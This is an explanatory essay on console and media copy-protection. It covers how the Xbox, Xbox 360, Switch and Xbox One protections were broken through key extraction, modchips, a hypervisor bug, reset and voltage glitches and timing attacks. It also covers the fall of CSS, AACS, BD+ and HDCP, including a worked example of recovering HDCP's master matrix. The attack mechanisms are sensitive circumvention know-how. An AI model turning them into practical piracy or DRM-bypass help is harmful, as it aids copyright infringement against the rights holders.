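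Huang would have needed to strip six or seven layers of metal and use an electron microscope to open the support chip, or tap 128 data wires to record the main memory. But the secret code also passed between two support chips over a connection with only ten signals, which ran in straight lines across the board. Commercial equipment for recording this type of connection cost more than $25,000. Huang instead designed a small circuit board to tap the lines and attached it to a programmable chip left over from his thesis work. The project took three weeks of his spare time and cost about $50 per board.

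Huang found the key by trying each run of 16 bytes in the recording until one decrypted the flash contents into something that looked like a program. Every Xbox contained the same key, so this was a class break. MIT published the memo on 26 May 2002, about six months after the console's launch.

The secret code was also supposed to reject any altered version of the next program. A signature check would not fit in 512 bytes, so Microsoft's engineers tried to use the decryption to detect changes. Some ciphers use each decrypted byte to decrypt the bytes after it, so a change anywhere garbles everything that follows. With such a cipher, the console only has to check that the last four bytes are correct. The old code in the flash used RC5, a cipher of this kind, but Microsoft replaced it with RC4 late in development. RC4 decrypts each byte independently, so an attacker who had the key could change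 anything except the last four bytes and the program would still pass. Huang's slides contain the same misunderstanding of RC4, so it was evidently an easy mistake.

Modchips soon followed. The first ones contained a replacement for the flash memory and needed 31 soldered wires. Hackers then noticed that the console would start from an external chip if its own flash memory seemed empty. This feature was left over from the factory, where Microsoft saved money by soldering blank flash chips onto the board and filling them there. Modchips that used it needed only nine wires, and some had spring-loaded pins and needed no soldering. Customers could fit one within minutes.

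### Microsoft's repair

Microsoft scrapped thousands of finished support chips and made new ones with a different key and an extra check. The chip's 512 bytes of boot code had little room left for the check, so Microsoft's engineers used the Tiny Encryption Algorithm (TEA) to compute a hash. Schneier's textbook on cryptography had warned against using TEA this way, because flipping a certain pair of bits leaves the hash unchanged. Hackers flipped such a pair in a jump instruction, which sent the processor to their own code.

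The Xbox Linux Project read out the new secret code within two weeks of the revised console's release, without having to record the data on a fast connection. Intel's processor had a pin, kept for compatibility with old PC software, that could force one bit of every memory address to zero. With that bit at zero, the processor fetched its first instruction from the replaceable flash memory instead of from the secret code.

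A flaw found by a hacker called visor also remained after the repair. If the check failed, the secret code was meant to run past the end of the address range and crash. AMD's processors crash there, but Intel's continue from address zero, where an attacker could place instructions. Microsoft had switched from AMD to Intel during development and had apparently not retested the code. To correct these flaws, Microsoft would have had to scrap more chips, which it considered too expensive. According to Steil, a second correction would have made modchips virtually impossible.

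Other attacks needed no changes to the chips. Several games, including *MechAssault*, did not check the length of text in saved games, so an overlong name could overwrite part of the program. Every game ran with full control of the hardware, so a doctored saved game on a USB stick could take over the console. The Xbox Linux Project had this attack working in January 2003. The project offered to keep the attack secret if Microsoft allowed Linux on the Xbox, got no answer and published it in July.

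The group then found that the console's menu program verified all its data files except two fonts, and that a faulty font could take over the console every time it started. Microsoft corrected the menu program and later blocked the old version. Hackers switched to another program with the same flaw, then to a third when Microsoft blocked that one too. Every game with online features used the third program, so Microsoft could not block it without breaking those games.

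### The Xbox 360's processor

For the Xbox 360, released in November 2005, Microsoft wanted to put the security system inside the processor. According to Copetti, who writes detailed studies of console hardware, Intel would not share its designs but IBM agreed to. The new processor had 32 kilobytes of boot ROM, 64 times as much as the first Xbox had, which left room for a proper signature check. It also had 768 fuses, which stored a key unique to each console and a record of its updates.

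Games ran under a hypervisor, a small program that controlled what all other software could do and allowed only code signed by Microsoft to run. The processor encrypted the hypervisor's memory and checked it for tampering. It also encrypted game code, but had too little internal memory to store the hashes needed to check that code. It left game data unencrypted so that the graphics chip could use it.

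An update in October 2006 introduced a mistake in how the hypervisor handled requests from software. Each request identified a service by number, and the hypervisor was supposed to reject any number above 96. The number was 64 bits long, but the hypervisor checked only the lower 32 bits and then used all 64 to look up the service. An attacker could put a valid number in the lower 32 bits and use the upper 32 to point the hypervisor to unprotected memory, where they had placed their own list of services.

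According to *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Anonymous Hacker, 2007), the faulty update came out on 31 October 2006, and an attack was working by 16 November. The attack was demonstrated publicly on 30 December, 13 months after the console's launch. Microsoft released a fix on 9 January 2007, six days after learning the details.

Consoles without the fix stayed vulnerable. At first, attackers had to load modified data for the game *King Kong* each time they ran their own software. Later they delivered the attack through the system controller, a small chip that manages power and buttons, with help from a debugging port on the graphics chip. Microsoft had encrypted the controller's firmware but had not signed it, so attackers could alter it. Harrison and colleagues report that the simplest version of this attack added only a few resistors and diodes to the board.

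Owners of updated consoles had to reinstall the old software version. The fuses recorded which updates a console had installed, and the start-up code would not run anything older. To get past this, attackers had to edit a version number protected by a checksum, and computing the checksum required the console's secret key.

Attackers found the right checksum by timing rejections, because the console stopped comparing at the first wrong byte. Each correct byte delayed the rejection by about 2,200 microseconds, so they could work out the 16 bytes one at a time, in at most 4,096 attempts. Every console had a different key and needed its own run, but a small circuit on the board made the attempts automatically and finished within a day.

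Microsoft eventually blocked the old hypervisor, and hackers found no similar flaw in its successors, so they turned to the hardware. In August 2011, nearly six years after the console's launch, Hackaday's *run unsigned code on any xbox* (2011) reported that a hacker called GliGli had published the reset glitch. GliGli's own account, Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, explains that a normal signal on the processor's reset line restarts the processor, but an extremely short pulse only disturbs it. If the pulse arrives while the start-up code is comparing the next program's hash with the expected one, the comparison can wrongly show a match, and the console runs an altered program.

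The processor was too fast for a cheap modchip to hit the right moment, so the hackers first slowed it down. On early models, they used a test signal on the board to slow it by a factor of 128. The modchip then read the processor's status signals, which technicians use to diagnose faults, to detect when the comparison began. About 25% of attempts succeeded. An unmodified console gives up after five failed starts, which would happen 24% of the time at that rate, so the hackers changed the system controller's unsigned firmware to make the console keep trying.

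Microsoft responded with start-up code that added random delays and repeated its checks, but attackers found ways to load older code. According to GliGli, the program they attacked on the newer "slim" model did not check the fuses for revoked versions, so Microsoft could not block it with an update.

Changes to the circuit board did not stop hackers for long either. Microsoft removed the wires that carried the status signals, but the processor still produced the signals on pins near its edge. Someone began selling a plastic frame with spring-loaded contacts that reached those pins. Hackers also used a clock circuit to slow the processor. Microsoft moved that circuit into another chip, and the hackers learned to control it there.

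The attack became cheaper and faster. Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details* reports that inexpensive Chinese modchips outsold those of Team Xecuter, an established modchip group. Starting in 2021, its author developed a version that needs no modchip because the console's own system controller sends the reset pulse. On most slim models, this version starts almost instantly, whereas the earlier method could take several minutes.

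### The Xbox 360's disc drive

People could play copied games without defeating the processor. The processor could check that a game's code was genuine, but it relied on the drive to check that the disc was an original. Microsoft bought drives from several companies. Each drive shared a secret key with its console, and anyone who had the key could install a drive that accepted copies.

Harrison and colleagues describe how this protection failed repeatedly. One early drive kept its key unencrypted in a separate memory chip and accepted unsigned firmware. Another had encrypted firmware but also a factory mode in which anyone could replace it. Microsoft then introduced a drive with its memory inside the same package as the controller, but hackers found that it sent its key out through a port if it received power with the tray half open. The next revision sent the key through the main data cable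 instead.

When a further revision removed this feature, hackers lowered the drive's supply voltage until it could no longer read its memory. The drive then behaved as if its memory were empty and entered maintenance mode, which let the hackers read its contents. The next revision had no protection.

Microsoft later used a tiny wire inside the chip package to permanently write-protect one drive's memory. Hackers cut the wire by drilling into the package, a method they called the Kamikaze attack. A slightly misplaced drill could destroy the drive, but companies sold kits that set the drill's position and depth for beginners.

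The makers of most of these drives made the same mistake. They tried to keep people out of the maintenance mode instead of making the controller reject unsigned firmware. A later drive resisted both reading and rewriting, but hackers could still use the reset glitch to get its key from the processor and then install the key in a compatible drive controller. The protection held only once Microsoft combined a secure drive with a processor that resisted the glitch.

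Copetti says that Microsoft also introduced a new disc format in 2011, after various tools had defeated the old one. The new format needed less room for copy protection, so the space available for a game rose from 6.8 to 7.9 gigabytes.

### The last Xbox 360 board

The final version of the Xbox 360's circuit board, Winchester, withstood the reset glitch. Microsoft disabled the status signals inside the processor instead of just removing their wires, and it may also have added a filter that ignores very short reset pulses. Harrison and colleagues write that the board is widely considered secure against physical attacks. By then, most Xbox 360s were older models that still had the flaw.

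In early 2025, a hacker called Grimdoomer broke the Winchester model too, using only software. *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* describes the attack, called Bad Update. Grimdoomer had searched the hypervisor for flaws nearly 15 years earlier and found nothing notable. After seven years as a professional security engineer, Grimdoomer tried again and succeeded in two and a half months.

The attack exploited memory that the processor encrypted but didn't check for tampering. During a session, a given piece of data at a given address had only 1,024 possible encrypted forms, few enough to try them all. Grimdoomer could therefore replace encrypted data with other data that decrypted correctly. A small program that Microsoft had signed for a system update kept its working data in this memory and ran with the hypervisor's privileges. Grimdoomer took control of the hypervisor by changing that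 data while the program was using it.

The Xbox 360 hack Bad Update worked on about 35% of attempts, could take 20 minutes, and had to be repeated each time the console was switched on. Dubey (2025), in *Xbox 360 jailbreak gets easier with Bad Update 1.2*, reports that a new version in August raised the success rate to 80% and took under a minute in two demonstrations. Time Extension's *You Can Now Hack Any Xbox 360* (2025) says an owner needs only a USB stick, some software and the trial version of a game. According to Free60's *Bad Update Hack*, the attack works on system software from November 2019, which was still the latest version in October 2025.

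Winchester is still judged to resist physical attacks, but owners no longer need a physical attack to break it. The break came more than 19 years and two console generations after the Xbox 360's launch, too late to matter much commercially to Microsoft.

### The Nintendo Switch

Nintendo launched the Switch in 2017 with a standard Nvidia processor, the Tegra X1. In 2018 Kate Temkin and a group called ReSwitched published a flaw in its boot ROM, which they named *fusée gelée*. The boot ROM has a recovery mode, used when a device cannot start normally, that accepts data over USB. The code set aside a fixed amount of memory for this data but did not properly limit how much a computer could send. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory, including the address the processor would return to when it finished the task. An attacker could therefore make the processor run their own code before it had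 checked any signatures.

An owner could use the flaw without opening the console, with a piece of wire to enter the recovery mode and a USB connection to a PC or a small dongle. The chips were all equally vulnerable, and the per-unit cost *c* was close to zero.

Nobody can patch boot ROM, so, as Prado notes, the millions of consoles already sold with the original chip are permanently vulnerable. Nintendo responded by using a revised chip in new consoles. The flaw was in Nvidia's code, so other products that use the original chip could be vulnerable too.

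In 2020 Team Xecuter released modchips that broke the revised Switch and the smaller Switch Lite with a voltage glitch during start-up. By 2023 hobbyists had made a similar modchip from a Raspberry Pi microcontroller that cost about a dollar. Both required opening the console and soldering tiny contacts, so the console's revised chip made each additional console harder to break but did not stop the attacks.

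### Mistakes that recurred

Many of these attacks used features that makers had included for manufacturing, testing or repair. The first Xbox could start from an external chip, the Xbox 360 had drives with maintenance modes and a processor that reported its start-up progress, and the Switch had USB recovery. Huang points out that a console with too much security is difficult to debug and manufacture. The first Xbox had a test point on the back of the board for every pin of its flash memory.

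Removing the wires to a feature that attackers used was rarely enough to stop them. Microsoft removed the connections for an external start-up chip from later versions of the first Xbox, but the support chip could still use one, so modchips were harder to install but still worked. Removing the connections for the Xbox 360's status signals also only made modchips harder to install, until Microsoft disabled the signals inside the processor.

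A signature shows that Microsoft approved a program, but it remains valid after someone finds a flaw in that program. Attackers therefore brought back old menu programs on the first Xbox, and an old hypervisor and old start-up code on the Xbox 360. Fuses can prevent this, but only if every stage of start-up checks them correctly.

Steil goes too far in arguing that obstacles do not slow hackers down significantly and that designers should either make an attack impossible or not bother. The Xbox 360's processor had no known flaw of this kind in its first year, and after Microsoft corrected the hypervisor, a console that stayed up to date was much harder to attack. Huang's more realistic test for a company that sells games is whether the protection lasts until the customer has bought enough of them. But a strong processor did little to help Microsoft meet that test as long as a weak disc drive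 let people play copied games.

Steil also says the first Xbox's security failed partly because Microsoft used one lock to keep out Linux users, hobbyist programmers and pirates. All three groups had a reason to break it and could use each other's discoveries. Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, and Steil says that no Linux hackers attacked it. That may have delayed a break, but pirates still developed modchips for the console.

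## Why did the Xbox One last twelve years?

Microsoft launched the Xbox One in 2013, and nobody publicly broke its root of trust until March 2026. The first Xbox had lasted about six months and the Xbox 360 about a year. Tony Chen, who helped design the Xbox One's security, said in his 2019 talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that hackers had modified every earlier console to enable piracy, and that the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 were the first to last almost six years. He was wrong about the PlayStation 4, because hackers had already taken over its operating system, but the Xbox One lasted more than six years after his talk.

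### A design that relies on one chip

Chen treated the console's owner as the attacker. He assumed that the owner could connect anything to any pin on the circuit board, according to *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1*, an account of one of his talks by the firmware company 3mdeb. Microsoft's designers therefore trusted only the main chip, whose 28 nm features they considered too small for anyone to alter at a reasonable price. They accepted that someone with a chipmaker's instruments could still get in. They wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600.

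The Xbox One's designers assumed that an attacker could tamper with anything the chip read from flash memory, the hard drive, a disc or even working memory. A separate security processor inside the main chip does all the work that involves secret keys. Harrison and colleagues explain that no other part of the chip can read those keys. On the Xbox 360, the main processor could read important keys, so anyone who took control of it could copy them. The Xbox One also makes each key available only at the stage of start-up that needs it.

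After start-up, a hypervisor runs games, system functions and hardware drivers in separate virtual machines, self-contained environments that share the same hardware. The security processor gives each virtual machine its own key for encrypting memory. If a flaw lets a game write into the system's memory, the system reads only garbage, because it decrypts with a different key. Harrison and colleagues note that this would prevent attacks like the one of 2006, which steered the Xbox 360's hypervisor into unencrypted memory.

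Microsoft could also replace all of the software after a break, except the security processor's boot ROM. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a summary of the talk that announced the 2026 break, explains that the keys change between versions, so an attacker who breaks one version cannot decrypt or run later updates and games. The security processor also blocks revoked versions, because attackers had repeatedly brought back old code on the Xbox 360.

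But cryptography cannot protect every pin. Harrison and colleagues point out that both ends of a connection must be able to run it. Unlike a program in a memory chip, the voltage from a power regulator cannot carry a signature. The power supply was therefore among the parts Chen expected owners to attack, and Microsoft had to defend it by other means, such as repeated checks and random pauses in the boot ROM.

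### What attackers had managed by 2024

In a 2024 survey of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison and colleagues found no modchips for the Xbox One. They concluded that the latest consoles, with strong and carefully implemented designs, had no known weakness to modchips.

Software attackers had got a little further. In July 2024, Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released Collateral Damage, an exploit for the Xbox One and its successors, the Xbox Series X and S, that gave owners full control of the virtual machine that runs apps. De Meo explains in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that owners could already control this environment through Microsoft's developer mode, and that the exploit did not allow piracy. Xbox One Research (2024), a hobbyist group's website, reported within about a month that Microsoft had fixed the flaw and withdrawn the app that the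 exploit used.

The same group published a way to copy games off a console by exploiting a flaw in one game. According to a commenter on the forum Hacker News, hobbyists used the 2024 exploit to obtain a console edition of *Minecraft*, which they then ran on a PC. So some attacks succeeded during the twelve years, but it took that long for anyone to break the part on which everything else relied. Until then, the virtual machines worked as Chen's team had intended, since an attacker who took over one did not gain control of the whole console.

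### Two faults in the boot ROM

Security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the break, a voltage glitch against the security processor's boot ROM that he called Bliss, at the RE//verse conference in March 2026. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One*, the boot ROM contains only about 19 kilobytes of executable code, which Microsoft had reviewed heavily. The chip also had error-checked instructions, random delays and no usable debugging connection.

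The attack needs two faults in the same start-up. The first stops the processor from switching on its memory protection, which would confine each part of the code to its own area. The second diverts the processor to data the attacker supplied. Each fault succeeds about 1% of the time, so both succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. It took millions of automated restarts to find timings that worked even this often.

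The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a blog post retelling the talk, is a weaker source but gives more detail. It says Gaasedelen began in early 2024 and had never glitched hardware before. About half of the instructions the boot ROM executed were random pauses, so he could not just disturb the voltage after a fixed delay. He made progress when an early glitch switched on diagnostic codes that showed how far the start-up had got. Microsoft had disabled these codes with a fuse but left them in the boot ROM. Hackers had used similar signals to time the reset glitch on the Xbox 360.

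Gaasedelen could not tune the two faults entirely separately. Once the first had disabled the memory protection, the second needed very different settings, and he had to search for them again. The restarts wore out several of the console's flash memory chips. He used AI extensively to write programs that simulated the boot ROM, which let him test ideas without a large collection of hardware.

The break gives the attacker control before the console checks any of the software that loads later. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) quotes a report that the break lets the attacker run unsigned code at every level and decrypt games and firmware. Microsoft cannot patch the flaw because it is in the silicon and the boot ROM.

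Gaasedelen's attack works only on the original 2013 hardware. The CyberSec Guru writes that by the end of 2014 Microsoft had enabled circuits that detect sudden voltage drops, and that later models split the security work between two processors. Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could glitch the code that reads the detectors, but he has no plans to try.

### Could the break become a product?

An attack that works in a laboratory may not become a product that console owners can buy. Gaasedelen's attack takes one to 30 minutes to succeed, according to The CyberSec Guru. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, an average of 30 minutes would require five or six attempts per second. The reset glitch on early Xbox 360s worked on about 25% of attempts, a success rate 2,500 times higher, and still needed further work to become a convenient modchip.

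The CyberSec Guru reports that a cheap microcontroller and some soldering could reproduce the attack, and better timing might cut the wait to a few seconds. Someone would still have to write software that lets ordinary owners load games, which Gaasedelen has not done. He says he wants to help people repair and preserve consoles, for instance by replacing a failed disc drive, which the Xbox One ties to a particular circuit board. No modchip based on his work appears to have gone on sale by December 2026.

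Chen's $600 target helps explain which attacks the design could discourage. An attack is worth paying for if its average cost per console, including a share of the research cost, is less than the value of the games it unlocks. An attack that requires a laboratory for every console costs too much. Tarnovsky's method for opening Infineon's security chip, for example, would have cost more than $2,000 per chip in microscope time alone.

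A class break can pass the test because many owners can share the cost of the research. If the research cost $1 million and each modchip cost $100 to buy and fit, the attack would break even at $600 an owner with 2,000 buyers. The target is also a poor guide to the safety of secrets that all consoles share. 3mdeb mentions one such secret, a global key that the Xbox One makes available only during the boot ROM stage. Someone who extracted that key could share it with every other attacker, so the cost of extracting it should be compared with the value of breaking all the consoles. Gaasedelen also did not need to recover his costs from pirates.

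### Good engineering or little interest?

Many people think the Xbox One lasted because few attackers cared about it. Its official developer mode let owners run their own programs, including emulators for older consoles, so parts of the community considered a hack unnecessary, as Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* says. Most of the games were also available on PC, often in better versions, and commenters on Hacker News argued that pirates and cheaters used PCs instead. One wrote that an unmodified console could do most of what people had wanted from a hacked one, apart from playing pirated copies of *Halo 5* and a few other games.

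In terms of Chen's calculation, these alternatives reduced both the number of owners who would pay for an attack and the amount each would pay, while good engineering raised the cost of the research. Either the alternatives or the engineering could have kept modchip makers away, so the console's long life does not by itself show which mattered more.

Another commenter rejected the idea that nobody cared, writing that the people who had broken the Xbox 360 wanted to attack its successor but "were just outgunned". Developer mode also cannot explain the first two years, because Microsoft opened it on ordinary consoles only in 2016. It may still have helped protect the console later, as Steil argued Sony's Linux support did for the PlayStation 2. A commenter made a similar case about the PlayStation 3, where official Linux support gave hobbyists what they wanted and also led them to spend years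 attacking a strong hypervisor from inside Linux, even though an easier attack through USB was available all along.

The PlayStation 4 is the closest comparison because it came out in the same year and used related AMD security hardware. Sony, however, put most of the protection in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The console researchers Specter and ChendoChap explain in Help Net Security's *Inside console security* that the kernel handled communication with the security processor. An attacker who had exploited the kernel could alter that communication, and the security processor could not stop them from running their own code. By the end of 2026, the PlayStation 4 had long been able to run unapproved software, at least on vulnerable firmware versions.

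Sony offered no equivalent of developer mode, so the PlayStation 4 attracted hobbyists as well as pirates. The consoles' designs also contributed to the different results. Attackers who controlled the PlayStation 4's kernel had most of what they needed, whereas those who controlled the kernel of the Xbox One's app environment in 2024 still could not play pirated games.

Sony's next console had much stronger protection. The PlayStation 5 has a hypervisor that prevents changes to the kernel's code, and its processor can run that code without letting software read it, but attackers still found ways in. *PS5 Exploit So Bad That Hacker Was Afraid To Release It Patched* (Parker, 2026) reports that owners of some consoles could already run unauthorised game packages through slow and awkward workarounds. A hacker called Ark Sama had found a flaw that would let them run pirated games normally.

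Ark Sama reported the flaw through Sony's bug-bounty programme and promised to publish it once Sony had fixed it. Sony released the fix in firmware 14.20 in October 2026. Members of a PlayStation 5 hacking forum celebrated, because owners who had not installed the update would be able to use the exploit once it was published. At the end of 2026 the PlayStation 5 was therefore partly broken. Its protection depended on a console's firmware version, and Sony could still fix newly discovered flaws on consoles that stayed up to date.

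The Xbox Series X and S had no publicly known break of their root of trust by the end of 2026. They are newer than the Xbox One and have stronger defences against glitching, but they also have developer mode and share many games with the PC. As with the Xbox One, we therefore can't tell whether they survived because of their defences or because hackers had less reason to attack them.

Lack of interest probably accounts for part of the twelve years. Gaasedelen, working alone and new to glitching, broke the boot ROM in about two years, but he did not start until the console was ten years old. He had AI-written simulators and techniques that others had published by then, so an earlier attempt might have taken longer. Even so, a well-funded modchip maker working steadily from the beginning would probably have broken the console before 2026. Good engineering best explains why cheaper attacks failed,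 but weak demand may explain why nobody completed a more expensive one sooner.

Nintendo's Switch 2, launched in June 2025, should be a better test because it has new defences and attackers have strong reasons to break them. Nintendo sells its main games only on its own consoles and offers no public developer mode. Commenters on Hacker News still considered the Switch 2 unbroken in March 2026, and no full public break appears to have followed by December. The commenters said that Nvidia had removed the USB recovery mode that attackers used to break the first Switch, and now used several processors that check one another. One commenter predicted that the console would stay unbroken until 2035, while another predicted about a year.

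## Why did the protections on DVD, Blu-ray and HDCP fail?

Film studios do not make the machines that play their discs, whereas Microsoft designed every Xbox One. A disc has to work in players from dozens of companies, including programs on ordinary PCs, and each player must hold a key that can be used to decrypt the film. An attacker can therefore choose the player that hides its key worst. Once someone has decrypted a film, anyone can copy the result, however well the other players hide their keys.

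### DVD

From about 1996, studios encrypted DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS). Each licensed manufacturer received a player key. A disc carried about 400 copies of its disc key, each encrypted under a different player key, so any licensed player could decrypt one of them. The keys were only 40 bits long, and the designers relied on keeping the cipher secret.

In 1999 hackers found that a software DVD player made by Xing Technology stored its player key unencrypted. That October, three people released DeCSS, a free program that decrypts DVDs. The only one known by name, the Norwegian programmer Jon Lech Johansen, was tried in Norway and acquitted.

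Studios could have left Xing's key off new discs, but the cipher was too weak for that to help. Within weeks of the DeCSS release, a cryptographer showed that a PC could work out a disc key in under a minute without any player key. Programmers still maintain libdvdcss, the free software that lets players such as VLC open DVDs, and released a new version in July 2026.

### How Blu-ray revokes a player

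The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) protects Blu-ray and its defunct rival HD DVD, which both went on sale in 2006. Its designers used AES with 128-bit keys and published the specification. They assumed that some players would leak their keys, and wanted to stop those players from playing new discs without affecting the others.

Each player holds a set of secret device keys. Each disc holds a media key block, which is a list of encrypted copies of one media key. The player uses its device keys to calculate a processing key, which decrypts one of the copies. The media key then helps unlock the title key, which decrypts the film. A revoked player cannot decrypt any of the copies.

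AACS supports about two billion (2³¹) players. An encrypted media key takes 16 bytes, so a list with a separate copy for each player would fill 34 gigabytes, more than a single-layer Blu-ray disc holds. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), the official specification, describes a much shorter list based on a tree.

Each player is a leaf of a tree that splits in two at every level. Each point in the tree has a key, and a player that has one key can calculate all the keys below it, but none above. The licensing authority gives each player enough device keys to calculate every key in the tree except those on the path from its own leaf to the top. A player can therefore calculate every other player's leaf key but not its own. To revoke one player, the authority encrypts the media key with that player's leaf key, so that only the other players can decrypt it.

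AACS can revoke several players at once because each branch of the tree also has its own independent set of keys. Suppose there are eight players and the authority wants to revoke players 2 and 7. It encrypts one copy of the media key with player 2's leaf key in the branch that contains players 1 to 4. Players 1, 3 and 4 can open this copy. Player 2 cannot, and players 5 to 8 have no keys for that branch. The authority encrypts a second copy with player 7's leaf key in the other branch, and players 5, 6 and 8 can open that one.

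AACS LA says the list needs an average of 1.28 encrypted copies per revoked player. Revoking 1,000 players would therefore add only about 20 kilobytes of key data to each disc. Each player also has to store only a modest number of keys. The cryptographer Hal Finney says AACS in practice used trees with 22 levels, which works out at about 250 device keys per player.

As a further safeguard on PCs, the disc drive checks the player program before giving it some of the data it needs. Each new disc can carry a newer list of revoked programs, and the drive stores the latest list it has read. Inserting a new disc can stop a newly revoked program from playing discs in that drive.

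### Keys from software players

The first attacks took title keys from player programs running on PCs. In December 2006 a programmer using the name muslix64 released BackupHDDVD, which could decrypt an HD DVD if the user supplied its title key. According to the blog of Princeton University's technology-policy centre (CITP), this was cumbersome because somebody had to buy each film, extract its key and publish it.

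In February 2007 a member of the Doom9 forum, writing as Arnezami, extracted a processing key that worked on every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on sale. Financial Cryptography's *Hal Finney on 'AACS and Processing Key'* (2007) explains why one key worked on all of them. Before anyone had broken a player, the AACS licensing authority had none to revoke, so it treated one unused leaf of the key tree as a revoked player and encrypted all the early discs for every player except that one. This required only a single processing key. Users still needed an identifying number from each disc, which attackers obtained by eavesdropping on a drive's USB connection or altering the drive's firmware.

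The licensing authority and the film industry sent legal letters to websites that published the processing key, and users responded by posting it in many more places. Finney thought the legal campaign was out of proportion, since new discs would soon make the key useless. The more lasting problem, he pointed out, was that every player could calculate the same key, so publishing it did not reveal which player had leaked it. He suggested that the authority put each software player in a different branch so that each would use a different key.

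Device keys also leaked that month, and the authority prepared its first revocation. Its contracts required it to give player manufacturers 90 days' notice. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), the first discs to exclude the leaked keys were due to go on sale on 22 May 2007. On 17 May SlySoft, an Antiguan company that sold copying software, updated its program AnyDVD to decrypt them. SlySoft had apparently taken a key from another player and kept it secret until the authority had revoked the others.

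The authority could still find out which player SlySoft had broken. A commenter on the Princeton article suggested making a test disc that only half of the players could open. If AnyDVD opened it, the broken player was in that half; if not, it was in the other. The authority could then divide that half again, and ten test discs would pick out one player from 1,000. But manufacturers would then have another 90 days, during which all new discs could still be copied.

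### The race between leaks and revocations

Princeton CITP's *AACS*, a post from the same series, modelled this contest. Suppose attackers need an average time *C* to break another player, and a film earns most of its money within a time *L* of its release. If both sides play as well as possible, the studio keeps roughly *C*/(*C* + *L*) of the extra revenue that unbreakable protection would have earned. The attackers do best to wait until several new discs have come out before using a new key, because using it lets the authority revoke it.

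If a player takes three weeks to break (*C*) and a film sells for twelve weeks (*L*), the studio keeps 3/15, or 20%. The guess in the post was that *C* would be weeks and *L* months. A commenter pointed out that films stayed in the DVD sales charts for at most five weeks, and put *L* at two or three weeks. If *L* were also three weeks, the studio would keep half.

In the model, everyone can use a leaked key without trouble, which understates how well AACS worked. Another commenter objected that protection has no value in the model once *C* is zero, although studios still used CSS on DVDs years after its defeat. The model also overstates AACS's strength in one respect, because the authority can revoke a key as soon as the attackers use it, without the 90-day wait.

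Freedom to Tinker reported that Hollywood had released four generations of discs with different keys, and that popular tools could decrypt them all. By then the leading attackers were companies rather than hobbyists. SlySoft had paying customers, some of whom only wanted to watch their own discs on monitors that AACS did not approve.

AACS protected keys better in stand-alone players than in PC programs. Finney believed that each stand-alone player had its own keys, whereas all copies of a PC program shared one set. At a 2007 event of the German hackers' association CCC, the digital-rights group EFF explained that stand-alone players also used extra data on the disc that PC drives did not read. Keys taken from a stand-alone player would therefore not work with an ordinary PC drive. This confined most of the damage to PC programs, which their makers could update over the internet but which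 were also the easiest to attack.

The revocation mechanism therefore worked, but it was too slow. Unlike CSS, it meant that a copying program needed regular updates, and somebody had to keep breaking players to supply them.

Blu-ray had a second layer of protection, BD+, designed by Cryptography Research, the firm that had discovered differential power analysis. A BD+ disc carries a small program that runs on a virtual machine inside the player. The program can check whether the player appears genuine and repair parts of the video that the studio has deliberately damaged. Studios could write a different program for each new disc, so they did not have to wait for a revocation.

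The first BD+ discs came out in October 2007, after an industry analyst predicted that the system would last ten years. SlySoft's AnyDVD could copy them by March 2008. An attacker with a good imitation of the virtual machine can let the disc's own program make the repairs. Later BD+ programs checked for differences between imitations and real players, much as BSkyB had broadcast messages to catch clone cards. Some delayed SlySoft for weeks, but none stopped it permanently.

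### HDCP and its arithmetic

The player decrypts the video on the disc, and High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts it again for the cable to the screen. Intel's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2000) set out the first version. HDCP has to let any player agree on a secret key with any screen, whoever made them and without an internet connection.

The HDCP authority gives each device 40 private numbers of 56 bits each and a 40-bit public number in which exactly 20 bits are 1s. When two devices connect, they exchange public numbers. Each device then adds up its private numbers at the positions where the other's public number has a 1, and keeps the last 56 bits of the total. Both devices get the same result, which becomes their shared key.

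The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten gave a small example in Princeton CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes*. Here each device has four private numbers instead of 40, and its public number selects two positions:

| Device | Positions its public number selects | Private numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 26, 19, 12, 7 |
| B | 2 and 4 | 13, 13, 22, 5 |
| C | 1 and 3 | 22, 16, 5, 19 |
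| D | 2 and 3 | 10, 21, 11, 14 |

When A and B connect, A adds its second and fourth numbers and gets 19 + 7 = 26. B adds its first and second and gets 13 + 13 = 26. They agree because the authority calculates all private numbers from one secret table, the master matrix. In this example it is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 19 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| **Row 2** | 7 | 12 | 9 | 1 |
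| **Row 3** | 3 | 9 | 2 | 13 |
| **Row 4** | 6 | 1 | 13 | 4 |

A's public number selects positions 1 and 2, so its private numbers are the sum of rows 1 and 2. B's private numbers are the sum of rows 2 and 4. The table reads the same across as down, so A and B both add 7, 12, 6 and 1.

The system is linear, meaning it only adds numbers from the table, and an attacker can undo addition. Suppose the attacker has extracted the private numbers of all four devices. Adding A's to C's and subtracting D's cancels rows 2 and 3 and leaves twice row 1, which is 38, 14, 6, 12. Halving this gives row 1. Subtracting row 1 from A's numbers gives row 2, subtracting it from C's gives row 3, and subtracting row 2 from B's gives row 4.

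The attacker now knows everything the authority knows. If a fifth device's public number selects positions 1 and 4, its private numbers are the sum of rows 1 and 4, which is 25, 8, 16, 10. The attacker can calculate them without opening the device.

The real master matrix has 40 rows and 40 columns. In 2001, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that 40 devices are enough to recover it in seconds on a desktop computer. The devices' 40 public numbers must be independent, so that each device adds information the others don't provide. A random set of 40 devices meets this condition 29.5% of the time, but a random set of 44 contains 40 that do 94% of the time, and a set of 50 does 99.9% of the time. HDCP devices give out their public numbers freely, so an attacker can check for independence before opening any of them.

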